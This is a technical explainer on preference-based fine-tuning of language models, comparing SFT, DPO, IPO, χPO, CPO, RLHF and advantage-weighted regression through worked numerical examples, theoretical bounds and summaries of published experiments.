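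Long answers can easily have large implicit rewards. If a policy makes each token of a 500-token answer 10% more probable than the reference does, the answer's log-probability rises by about 48. At β = 0.1, its implicit reward is then 4.8, so V_max must be at least 9.5 and the factor is about 190 million. The true requirement may be far smaller, since the theorem allows for the worst policy in Π, but the bound cannot show that a realistic number of edits is enough.

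The detailed proof by Misra and colleagues gives a weaker result than the theorem in their main text. The proven result has C² instead of C, and V_max/β instead of V_max inside the slope. With V_max = 5 and β = 0.1, the change inside the slope raises the factor from 22,600 to about 10⁴³.

One step of the proof also treats each edited answer as a fresh draw from the target, independent of the draft, but real edits usually keep most of the draft. If every edit were a fresh draw, the edited answers would follow the target exactly, and SFT would have no lasting error either. The coverage condition should instead use the pairs that users produce. DPO's data requirement would then depend on the user after all, because an unedited draft is identical to its preferred version and gives DPO no training signal. In the running example, 29% of records contain two different answers when the user replaces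 half the drafts, but only 6% do when the user replaces a tenth.

The theorem applies to DPO with the factor β removed from its loss, because the balance equation already contains β. Keeping the factor at 0.1 would raise every ratio π\*/π_ref to the tenth power. This would help in the running example, where the rewards are right, but it would also magnify any errors.

DPO also depends on using the correct reference policy, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Records of user edits often meet this condition because the developer knows which model wrote the drafts, but datasets that combine answers from several models may not.

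### Learning the cost of an answer

The third method trains a cost model to predict how much editing a draft will need, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy with low predicted cost. This method generates new answers during training but needs no new edits. Misra and colleagues make it pessimistic by considering every cost function that fits the data reasonably well and giving each answer the highest cost that any of them predicts. This prevents an unfamiliar answer from receiving a low cost just because the data contain little information about it.

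The method comes within ε of the target with a number of edits of order

[ log(|Π|/δ) + C\*² d log(|F|/δ) ] / ε².

F is the set of cost functions the model can learn, and it must contain the true one. The eluder dimension d measures how hard it is to predict the cost of a new answer from the costs of earlier ones, and it is small when the cost functions are linear in a few features. C\*² is the average of (π\*/π_ref)² over the reference policy's answers, and it is only 1.15 in the running example.

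This coverage condition applies only to the target, whereas DPO's coefficient C accounts for every policy in Π. The bound also holds without the balance equation, but it requires a simple and correctly specified cost function. Finding the highest plausible cost of every answer is impractical for a language model, and Misra and colleagues did not test the method.

### Strong and weak editors in an experiment

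The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write summaries and emails. Qwen 3 32B simulated the user by editing the drafts to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as a professional greeting or a question-and-answer format. The list depended on the kind of source article, which the writing model had to infer.

A "strong" user applied every preference on the list, and a "weak" user applied a random selection each time. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each kind of user and trained separate models on them. They tested every model with the strong user, on 200 new tasks with three random seeds. The table shows the average edit cost, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the length of the draft. Lower is better, and it can exceed 1.

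| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| SFT | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |

SFT behaved as its theorem suggests. On summaries, it removed over 40% of the edit cost when trained on the strong user's edits, but almost none when trained on the weak user's. DPO did better than SFT on the weak user's edits, reaching 0.827 on summaries against SFT's 0.930, but that difference is uncertain because the SFT result had a standard deviation of 0.19. The email results are clearer, since DPO reached 0.337 with either user.

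The results on the strong user's summaries are much harder to reconcile with the theory. There, DPO made the model worse than no training, and worse than DPO on the weak user's edits. The theorem does not rule this out, because 20,000 edits may be far too few for its guarantee to apply. But anyone who used the theorem to choose a method would have had no reason to expect this result.

Repetitive output probably contributed. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off outputs from all methods after 200 characters of repetition, but the user still had to delete the repeated text that remained. They also chose training settings by the probability the model gave to held-out edits, a measure that resembles the SFT loss and doesn't detect repetition in the model's own output.

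In a transfer test, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct played the user while the trained models stayed the same. Most of the pattern held, and DPO trained on the strong user's summaries still did worse than no training (0.965 against 0.850). But on the weak user's summaries, SFT now scored 0.770 and DPO 0.780, so the advantage that the theory had seemed to explain disappeared. Neither test involved people, and real users may edit less consistently than a model following a list.

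Misra and colleagues also tried choosing among the SFT, DPO and combined models during the test, according to how much editing each one's drafts had needed so far. This was rarely the best option, but it fell short of the best method in any column by at most 0.159, compared with 0.577 for SFT and 0.870 for DPO. It needs user feedback after training, so it is not an offline method.

### Adding an SFT term to DPO

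The combined method minimises

L_DPO(π) + λ L_SFT(π),

where the SFT loss uses the edited answers and λ sets its weight. It had by far the lowest edit cost on summaries. On emails it did slightly worse than DPO with the strong user's edits and much worse with the weak user's. In the transfer test it also beat DPO on the strong user's emails, by 0.241 to 0.296.

With unlimited edits, combining the losses would only give a return between those of SFT and DPO. In the running example, with half the drafts replaced and λ = 1, the ideal return is about 0.70, compared with 0.683 for SFT and 0.766 for DPO. The large gains on summaries must therefore come from reducing problems that the ideal calculation leaves out. One likely problem is that DPO's loss does not directly limit the probability of answers outside the recorded pairs.

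The SFT term provides such a limit. If the only pair in the running example shows the good answer beating the bad one, adding any amount of SFT loss makes the good answer the only solution. But if the recorded winner is mediocre, the same term makes the model always give the mediocre answer.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the SFT term from a cautious way of choosing a policy. They look for the policy that does best when an adversary picks the reward function. The adversary tries to make the policy look poor relative to a baseline policy, but pays a penalty for fitting the recorded comparisons badly. For a policy π and reward r, the objective is

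L_BT(r) + η [ E_π r − E_base r − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ],

where L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons, E_π and E_base are averages over the two policies' answers, and η sets the strength of the adversary. The policy maximises this expression and the adversary minimises it.

Under conditions that allow the order of the two choices to be swapped, the policy can respond to each r with the ideal policy π_r. The terms for π then add up to β log Z. Substituting r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z into the baseline's average reward cancels log Z and leaves

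L_DPO(π_r) − ηβ E_base log π_r,

plus a constant. If the baseline policy is the distribution of preferred answers, the second term is the SFT loss with weight ηβ.

For this method, Liu and colleagues bound the gap to any policy π that the data cover. The bound is of order

[ (1 + e^R)² (C_π² + 1) √( log(|𝓡|/δ) ) + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / √n.

Here R is the largest reward, |𝓡| measures the number of candidate reward functions, and C_π measures how well the pairs cover π and the baseline. Other policies need no coverage, because the adversary can assign low rewards to their unfamiliar answers. The exponential factor remains. It is 14 for R = 1 and 22,300 for R = 5, and the number of comparisons needed for a given gap grows with the square of this factor.

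The theorem also requires a very small SFT weight, proportional to 1/n. With 20,000 comparisons, R = 1 and a logarithmic term equal to 20, the weight would be about 0.00008. Misra and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.5 to 1, so the guarantee does not explain their result. Swapping the two choices is also easiest to justify when the set of reward functions is convex, and the rewards that a neural network can represent need not form a convex set.

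### The policy that a bound compares with

A learner that matched the target of Misra and colleagues at β = 1 would still earn 0.234 less than the expert in the running example, because the target itself has a return of only 0.766. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, instead measure the gap to the policy with the highest reward, ignoring the KL penalty. For DPO this gap is at most of order

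β KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + Λ d_P/(βn),

where π_opt is the optimal policy and n is the number of comparisons. The first term is the price of staying near the reference policy, and the second is estimation error. The result applies to log-linear policies, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of d_P features, and it requires n to be large enough.

Λ describes coverage and is large if some combination of features hardly varies within the pairs. For example, if the two answers in each pair always have the same length, the comparisons contain no direct information about whether longer answers are better.

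Increasing β raises one term and lowers the other. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, Λ and the omitted constants are 1, and the KL divergence is 0.69, as between the expert and the data policy in the running example. The bound is 0.70 at β = 1, 0.17 at β = 0.1 and just over 1 at β = 0.01. The best β is proportional to √(d_P/n), and so is the resulting bound.

RLHF has an estimation error of order √(d_R/n), where d_R is the number of features in the reward. This term does not contain β, so RLHF can use a β near zero, which makes its bound smaller than DPO's when the reward is much simpler than the policy. But if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, RLHF keeps an error that more data cannot remove, while Nika and colleagues show that the corresponding term for DPO can shrink with β.

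*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with the best policy under the KL penalty, as Misra and colleagues do, but doesn't assume log-linear policies. If DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of e² on the reference policy's answers, the gap is at most of order C_glo × e. The global coverage coefficient C_glo is the largest ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for any policy and answer. In the running example it is 5, because the rarest answer has probability 0.2 under the reference policy. For a language model it can be extremely large, since the reference policy gives most possible texts almost no probability.

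Song and colleagues also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Suppose the reference policy never gives one of three possible answers, and DPO underestimates the reward of each of the other two by 0.05. Those two then lose the same share of their ideal probability to the third, which gets 4.9% of the total probability at β = 1 and 39% at β = 0.1. The KL penalty is infinite in both cases, although the loss in return may be small at β = 1.

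RLHF needs only local coverage, which bounds the same ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. It samples answers from the policy during training and penalises the policy's actual divergence from the reference, so if the learned rewards are bounded, the policy cannot drift arbitrarily far. DPO measures this divergence only on recorded answers.

Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty on new answers from the model itself. Nobody has to judge these answers, but the model must generate them during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 49, against 69 for DPO.

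## When DPO's assumptions fail

DPO reaches the ideal policy if the model can represent that policy, the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the pairs cover every answer that matters. The result is useful only if the preferred answers and the reference policy are also reasonably good. When one of these conditions fails, DPO can make a model worse, even with unlimited comparisons.

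### A model too limited for the ideal policy

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it cannot set each answer's probability independently. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO does in that case. Each policy that the model can represent has an implicit reward r. DPO chooses the one with the smallest value of

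Σ n(y, y′) KL( P(y ≻ y′) ‖ P_r(y ≻ y′) ),

where n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between two answers, P is the judges' win rate and P_r is the win rate that r predicts. If one of the available rewards predicts every win rate correctly, the sum can reach zero and the counts have no effect. Otherwise the model has to fit some pairs badly, and the frequent pairs pull hardest on the result.

Their main example can be restated using the running example's rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability, and the model has one adjustable number, u. Raising u multiplies the good answer's weight by e^u and the mediocre answer's by e^(−u), and leaves the bad answer's weight unchanged. The model can therefore favour the mediocre answer over the bad one only by making the good answer less likely. The table shows what DPO learns at β = 1 from unlimited Bradley-Terry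 comparisons when nearly all of them involve the same two answers.

| | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Return | Return minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO, good against bad | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| DPO, good against mediocre | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| DPO, mediocre against bad | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
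| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

If the judges mostly compare the mediocre answer with the bad one, DPO lowers the return from 0.50 to 0.44 and makes the best answer the least likely. This happens even though the judges make no systematic mistakes and the reference policy covers every answer. Reinforcement learning on the true reward can't lower the return this way. The reference policy's KL penalty is zero, so any policy with a higher penalised score than the reference must also have a higher return.

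Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each recorded answer and minimises

−(1/N) Σ log σ( r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻) + δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻) ) + λ ‖ average of δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) ‖².

The extra numbers account for the part of the reward that the model can't represent. The second term restricts them to changes in reward that would not alter the policy produced by reinforcement learning, at least near the reference. In the example, δ must therefore be the same for the good and mediocre answers. With δ = 0.75 for both and 0 for the bad answer, u = 0.25 reproduces all three reward differences exactly. The return is then 0.55 regardless of which pairs are common, as long as the pairs connect all three answers.

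Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The base model answered 25.4% correctly, DPO 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%. The theory behind AuxDPO may not explain this large improvement. Because the model has many more parameters than the dataset has answers, the gradients in the penalty are usually linearly independent, and then only δ = 0 satisfies the restriction exactly. In that case, AuxDPO differs from DPO only because λ is finite, which allows some violation of the restriction.

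### Learning a reward first

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare DPO with RLHF in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, judging both by return minus the KL penalty. With unlimited data, the two methods are equally good if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the ideal policy. If only the policy model is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, while DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is too limited.

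An example with three answers shows both differences. Answers A and B are equally good, C is worth nothing, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Suppose the policy model must always place C's score halfway between the scores of A and B. It can then put A's score above C's only by putting B's score below C's by the same amount. The judges prefer A to C as often as they prefer B to C, so their preferences push the scores equally in opposite directions, and DPO returns the reference policy, however bad C is and whatever the value of β.

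A reward model without this restriction learns to score A and B above C. Reinforcement learning can then make C less likely by moving the policy towards either A or B. In a version where A and B are worth 12 points, β is 1 and the policy's scores have a limited range, C's probability falls from 33% to 12%. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO remains stuck in this version even if it keeps collecting comparisons of the policy's new answers with a sampling method designed for the purpose.

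Now suppose the halfway restriction applies to the reward model, while the policy can take any form. The best fit to the comparisons gives all three answers the same reward. RLHF then has no reward differences to optimise, so it returns the reference policy, but DPO finds the ideal policy.

If the reward model and the policy model are too limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO learn the same policy. If their limits differ, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, because the learned reward is twice as large as the true one and pushes the policy too far from the reference. The difference in that case is only about 0.000005 on a scale where a good answer is worth 1.

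They tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, with another model supplying the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO with the limited policy and worse with the limited reward model. These experiments used an online form of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset.

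#### Why the policy can be harder to learn than the reward

A reward model scores a complete answer, while a language model has to choose one token at a time. The ideal policy must therefore anticipate how the reference policy would continue after each token. For example, suppose an answer has two tokens and only the second affects the reward. After opening A, the reference policy chooses a second token worth 1 with probability 0.9, and after opening B with probability 0.1. All other second tokens are worth 0. At β = 1, the ideal policy treats the two openings as if their rewards were

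log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93 and log(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16.

The reward model can ignore the opening, but DPO has to learn this difference of 0.77.

Shi and colleagues show that DPO can need more data than learning a reward model. In their two-token problem, the first token's reward depends on only k of d features, but the ideal policy depends on many more because it also reflects the reference policy's behavior. After n comparisons, the squared error of a suitable reward learner is of order k log d / n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. With 1,000 features, of which 10 affect the reward, k log d is about 69, while d is 1,000.

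That reward learner has to search over sets of features, which is impractical when there are many. Shi and colleagues prove that a practical alternative has an error of order √(k log d / n). But their lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d², and in that range d/n is no larger than 1/√n. The theory therefore doesn't show that the practical reward learner needs less data than DPO. Their experiments do suggest that it does. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a GPT-2-large reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, and the difference was larger with fewer comparisons.

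### Judges who do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single reward, so it cannot describe a cycle in which judges usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A group of judges can easily produce such a cycle if some care most about accuracy, others about brevity and others about tone. DPO still returns a policy, but the result depends on which pairs the judges saw. This is because, for a policy that can take any form, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, with both averaged over the answers it was compared with in the data.

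Suppose that in the running example the good answer beats the mediocre one in 60% of comparisons, the mediocre answer beats the bad one in 60%, and the bad answer beats the good one in 60%. The table shows what DPO learns at β = 1 when it starts from the data policy.

| Pairs in the dataset | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
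| Good–mediocre and mediocre–bad | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Mediocre–bad and bad–good | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on several qualities. They took four answers to each prompt and compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality. After filtering, they had 118 sets of answers with a cycle and 4,924 with a strongly consistent order. Comparing pairs on different qualities makes cycles more likely, so a dataset whose judges all apply the same standard may contain fewer.

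#### Nearly unanimous judges and IPO

Bradley-Terry rewards also become unstable when judges nearly always agree. A win rate of 99% corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6, and 99.9% to a difference of 6.9. At β = 0.1, this small change multiplies the ideal odds between the two answers by about ten billion. If one answer always wins, the reward difference is infinite, and DPO pushes the other answer's probability to zero at any β.

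Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids this by using the win rate itself as the reward. Let w(y) be the chance that answer y beats an answer drawn from the distribution that supplied the pairs. As Chen and colleagues explain, IPO maximises the average of w minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( w(y)/β ).

For a recorded pair, the loss is

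( log( π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ) − 1/(2β) )².

Unlike DPO's loss on a pair with a single vote, this loss rises once the difference passes 1/(2β), so minimizing it doesn't push the difference any higher.

Suppose both answers in each pair of the running example come from the data policy, and the judges always choose the better one. DPO's return is then 1 at any β, while IPO's is 0.71 at β = 1. If the judges always choose the worse answer, DPO's return is 0 and IPO's is 0.48. IPO gives up some of the benefit of reliable judges to protect against unreliable ones.

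IPO also depends on sampling, even when the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, because w(y) depends on the opponents. Suppose answer A beats both B and C in 51% of comparisons, and B beats C in 90%. If all three appear equally often, w is 0.51 for A and 0.63 for B, so IPO favours B although A beats it. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution always avoids this problem. Sampling strong answers more often can help. If nearly all opponents are A, w falls to 0.50 for A and 0.49 for B, so IPO favours A. But when the judges agree on a consistent order, sampling strong answers more often tends to concentrate the policy on a few top answers.

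The effect can build up if each trained policy supplies the answers for the next round. If preferences among three answers form a symmetrical cycle, replacing the reference policy with the latest model in every round makes the answers' probabilities oscillate without settling. If the preferences follow a strongly consistent order, the same procedure eventually puts all the probability on one answer. Chen and colleagues find that keeping a fixed reference policy, mixing in answers from a fixed source and making smaller updates each reduce these problems.

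### Answers outside the pairs

Let the running example have a fourth answer, an empty reply, which is worth 0. The reference policy gives it 1% of the time and gives the other three in their usual proportions. No judge ever sees it. With unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of the other three answers and β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest for every policy of the form

0.683(1 − q), 0.166(1 − q), 0.151(1 − q), q,

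where q is the probability of the empty reply. The loss compares only the recorded answers with one another, so q cancels. The return is 0.766(1 − q), which can be anything from 0.766 down to almost zero. The KL-penalised objective would set q at 0.5%, but the DPO loss does not contain that information.

The model and the training process therefore determine q. For a tabular policy, gradient descent leaves an unseen answer's score unchanged but not its probability, although *What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem that the probability is unchanged. In the example, training lowers q from 1% to 0.8%, and would lower it by the same amount if the fourth answer were worth 1.5.

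#### How a preferred answer becomes less likely

Neural networks can move much more probability to unseen answers, because they generalise from the recorded ones. Suppose the good answer has 100 words, the mediocre one 150 and the bad one 200, and the model learns to give shorter answers more probability. Its only parameter, θ, is the amount it subtracts from an answer's log-probability for every 100 words, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows how DPO training proceeds as θ rises, with β = 1 and every vote recording a win for the good answer over the bad one.

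| θ | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Empty reply | DPO loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

At first the good answer gains probability from the bad one. Later both lose probability to the empty reply, to which the model assigns the highest probability because it has no words. The loss keeps falling because the bad answer loses probability faster than the good one. Researchers call this drop in the probability of preferred answers likelihood displacement.

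Votes for both sides would not necessarily prevent it. If the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, training stops when θ reaches 1/β. This is harmless at β = 1, but at β = 0.1, θ reaches 10 and the empty reply has a probability of 99.8%. The model fits every recorded reward difference correctly, but wrongly extends the pattern to the empty reply, which nobody compared, giving it an implied reward of 2.

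Displacement can also help if the unseen answer is better than both recorded ones. Gopalan and colleagues give a limited-capacity example of a more damaging failure, in which the best answer becomes less likely and a worse recorded answer becomes more likely. This can happen at the exact minimum of the loss, regardless of how training reaches it.

Adding an SFT term, as in the experiments on user edits, keeps the preferred answers likely. A related method, DPOP, adds a penalty when a preferred answer is less likely than under the reference policy. In the MMLU-Pro test by Gopalan and colleagues, DPOP scored 32.6%, between DPO and AuxDPO. Both remedies work well only if the preferred answers are good.

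#### Replacing the KL penalty with a stronger one

Another remedy, χ²-regularised preference optimisation (χPO), makes it more expensive to raise an answer's probability far above its reference level. It adds the χ² divergence to the KL penalty:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )².

Let z be the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Under the KL penalty alone, the ideal policy satisfies r = β log z plus a constant. With both penalties it satisfies

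r = β( z + log z ) + constant.

χPO therefore uses the DPO loss with z + log z in place of log z. For large z the first term dominates, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to r/β instead of exponentially. Take β = 0.1 and an answer whose reward is 1 higher than that of an answer with z = 1. The KL penalty allows its probability to rise 22,000-fold, while the combined penalty allows a factor of about 9.

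The difference matters when a model overestimates the reward for an unfamiliar answer. Suppose it learns the correct rewards for the three recorded answers but assigns the empty reply a reward of 2. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy under the KL penalty gives the empty reply 99.8% of the time and has a return near zero. Under the combined penalty, the ideal policy gives the empty reply 10% of the time and has a return of 0.89.

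Even with the χPO loss, the three recorded answers alone don't determine the empty reply's probability. The protection also depends on a limit on the size of the implicit rewards. With such a limit, χPO can raise any answer's probability by at most a factor of roughly the limit divided by β. For DPO, the corresponding factor is exponential in that ratio, which is too large to prevent much.

### Poor preferred answers

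*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that the quality of the preferred answers had a large effect in its experiments. The experiments used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter SFT model on pairs selected from five answers per prompt, which differed in quality as scored by a reward model. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on UltraFeedback prompts. The SFT model scored 12.7 before DPO.

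| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Replacing the best preferred answer with a low-quality one lowers the score by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected answer lowers it by at most 3. In a further test, better preferred answers with nearly the same quality gap between the two answers raised the score by 7 to 9 points, while a wider gap with the same preferred answers raised it by only about 1. This suggests that the gap is not the main reason the preferred answer matters more.

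Even the low-quality preferred answers doubled the SFT model's score on UltraFeedback. They were much less useful on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where they raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 15.2 but lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 66.5%. The choice of pairs mattered little for mathematics, with all seven combinations in the table scoring between 78.6% and 80.8% on GSM8K.

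The preferred answers matter most when the rejected answers come from the current model, as in SPIN. Near the start of training, DPO gives every pair about the same weight. The push away from the rejected answers then averages to zero, because the average of ∇log π over a policy's own answers is zero. This leaves the SFT gradient on the preferred answers and a weak pull towards the reference policy. On AlpacaEval 2, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and SFT on the same preferred answers scored 35.8.

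Replacing some of the rejected answers with the model's own helped more when the preferred answers were good. When 10% of the data came from the model itself, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good preferred answers and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones.

### A reference policy that favours the worse answer

Even correct comparisons may not overcome a poor reference policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from the relation

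log( π\*(y⁺)/π\*(y⁻) ) = log( π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻) ) + ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )/β.

The ideal policy π\* gives the preferred answer more often than the rejected one only if the right-hand side is positive. When experts supply 10% of the data in the running example, the reference gives the good answer 25% of the time and the bad one 45%. At β = 1, the reward difference is large enough to reverse this order. At β = 5, it is too small, and the ideal policy still gives the bad answer more often (41% versus 28%).

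Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every pair. That claim is too strong. With unlimited Bradley-Terry votes and a model that can represent π\*, both methods reach π\* even when π\* favours the bad answer, as Shi and colleagues also prove. With only one vote per pair, DPO pushes the difference towards infinity, which doesn't match RLHF's finite target whether or not the condition holds. The condition is better understood as a test of whether the shared target ranks the two answers correctly.

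By that test, the target is often wrong. Yang and colleagues find that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs in a dataset built from UltraFeedback prompts, using Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference's log-probability differences have a standard deviation of 47, while the reward term averages 0.2. But at β = 0.1, that average means a reward difference of 0.02, so judges would pick the better answer just 50.5% of the time. This suggests the scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. Long answers also have low probabilities whatever their quality, so the condition can fail just because the better answer is longer.

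DPO training can stall when the preferred answer starts out much less likely than the rejected one. Suppose its log-probability starts 47 nats lower and β = 0.1. The factor that scales this pair's gradient starts at 0.5 but falls to 0.009 by the time the two answers are equally likely. The factor shrinks this early because it depends on how much the log-probability gap has improved over the reference model, not on which answer is now more likely.

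Constrained preference optimisation (CPO), the repair that Yang and colleagues propose, demands a larger improvement:

−log σ( r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻) − γ( 1/π_ref(y⁺) + 1/π_ref(y⁻) ) ).

With a large enough γ, the ideal solution makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one in every pair. The margin as written is unusable for long answers, because 1/π_ref is about 10⁴³ for an answer with a log-probability of −100. A practical version has to rescale these probabilities.

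CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The advantage was larger when Yang and colleagues degraded the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected answers. When they used 20% of the data for this, CPO scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 17.2%. At 40%, the scores were 24.3% and 16.0%. The remaining comparisons kept their original labels, so these tests favour a method that relies more on labels. If a judge preferred the worse answer, CPO would reinforce that mistake more strongly than DPO.

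### Better rankings and worse answers

Developers often monitor DPO by checking how many held-out pairs the model ranks correctly. This check would miss the failure in the empty-reply example, because the model ranks all three recorded answers correctly at every positive θ, even as its return rises and then collapses.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. As DPO moved the model further from the reference model, its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs of replies written by others kept improving. But the win rate of its own replies against the reference model's rose to a peak and then declined.

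RLHF's learned reward and win rate rose together over the range that He and colleagues tested. But at small KL divergences from the reference, before DPO's win rate began to fall, DPO won more often than RLHF did at similar divergences. This suggests that human comparisons are a better guide than a learned reward model while the policy stays near the data. The result also gives developers a reason to stop DPO early, and to choose the stopping point by judging new answers instead of ranking old ones. The experiment covers one dataset, and RLHF might also decline if training continued longer.

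Ultra-DPO, the method that He and colleagues propose, adds a term computed on the model's own new answers. It uses DPO's implicit reward to score them, so it needs neither new judgements nor a separate reward model. He and colleagues report that it beats DPO, RLHF and several online methods on multiple benchmarks. The gradient of the added term is

λ(β₁ − β₂) × average of log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ∇log π(y),

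where β₁ scales the implicit reward and β₂ the KL penalty. The average is exactly the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). If β₂ is larger than β₁, the term penalises distance from the reference, as HyPO does. If β₁ is larger, it rewards that distance and reinforces whatever the implicit reward already favours. In the example above, that is the empty reply.

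## Good and bad steps within one demonstration

A single weight or preference label for a whole demonstration applies equally to every step. In longer tasks, one demonstration often contains both good and bad steps. For example, a person may guide a robot arm to the right object, fumble the grasp and then place the object perfectly.

Suppose couriers drive from a depot to a bridge and then to a customer. On each leg, the fast road earns 1 point and the slow road earns 0. Half of the couriers know only the depot's side of the river, so they take the fast road and then the slow one. The other half do the reverse. Every drive earns 1 point, so a filter on total reward keeps all the drives or none, and weights based on total reward are all equal. With or without these weights, SFT learns to take the fast road half the time on each leg. It earns 1 point on average, while a policy that always took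 the fast road would earn 2.

Researchers call this kind of combination stitching. It is possible here because both groups cross the same bridge and the policy's only input there is the location. If the input also included the first road, the learner would have to generalise from drives that reached the bridge the other way, because every recorded drive that arrived by the fast road continued on the slow one.

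### Values and advantages

To weight single steps, a learner has to estimate what each one contributes. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in situation s and then following a given policy. The state value V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over that policy's own actions. The advantage is the difference,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation.

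The couriers' data policy takes each road half the time. At the bridge, the fast road has a value of 1 and the slow road 0, so V is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. At the depot, the fast road earns 1 point immediately and 0.5 on average after the bridge, for a value of 1.5. The slow road has a value of 0.5, so the advantages are again 0.5 and −0.5.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is weighted SFT in which each step has the weight exp(A/β). The table compares it with weighting whole drives.

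| Method | Chance of the fast road on each leg | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Weighting whole drives by total reward | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AWR, β = 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| AWR, β = 0.2 | 0.993 | 1.99 |

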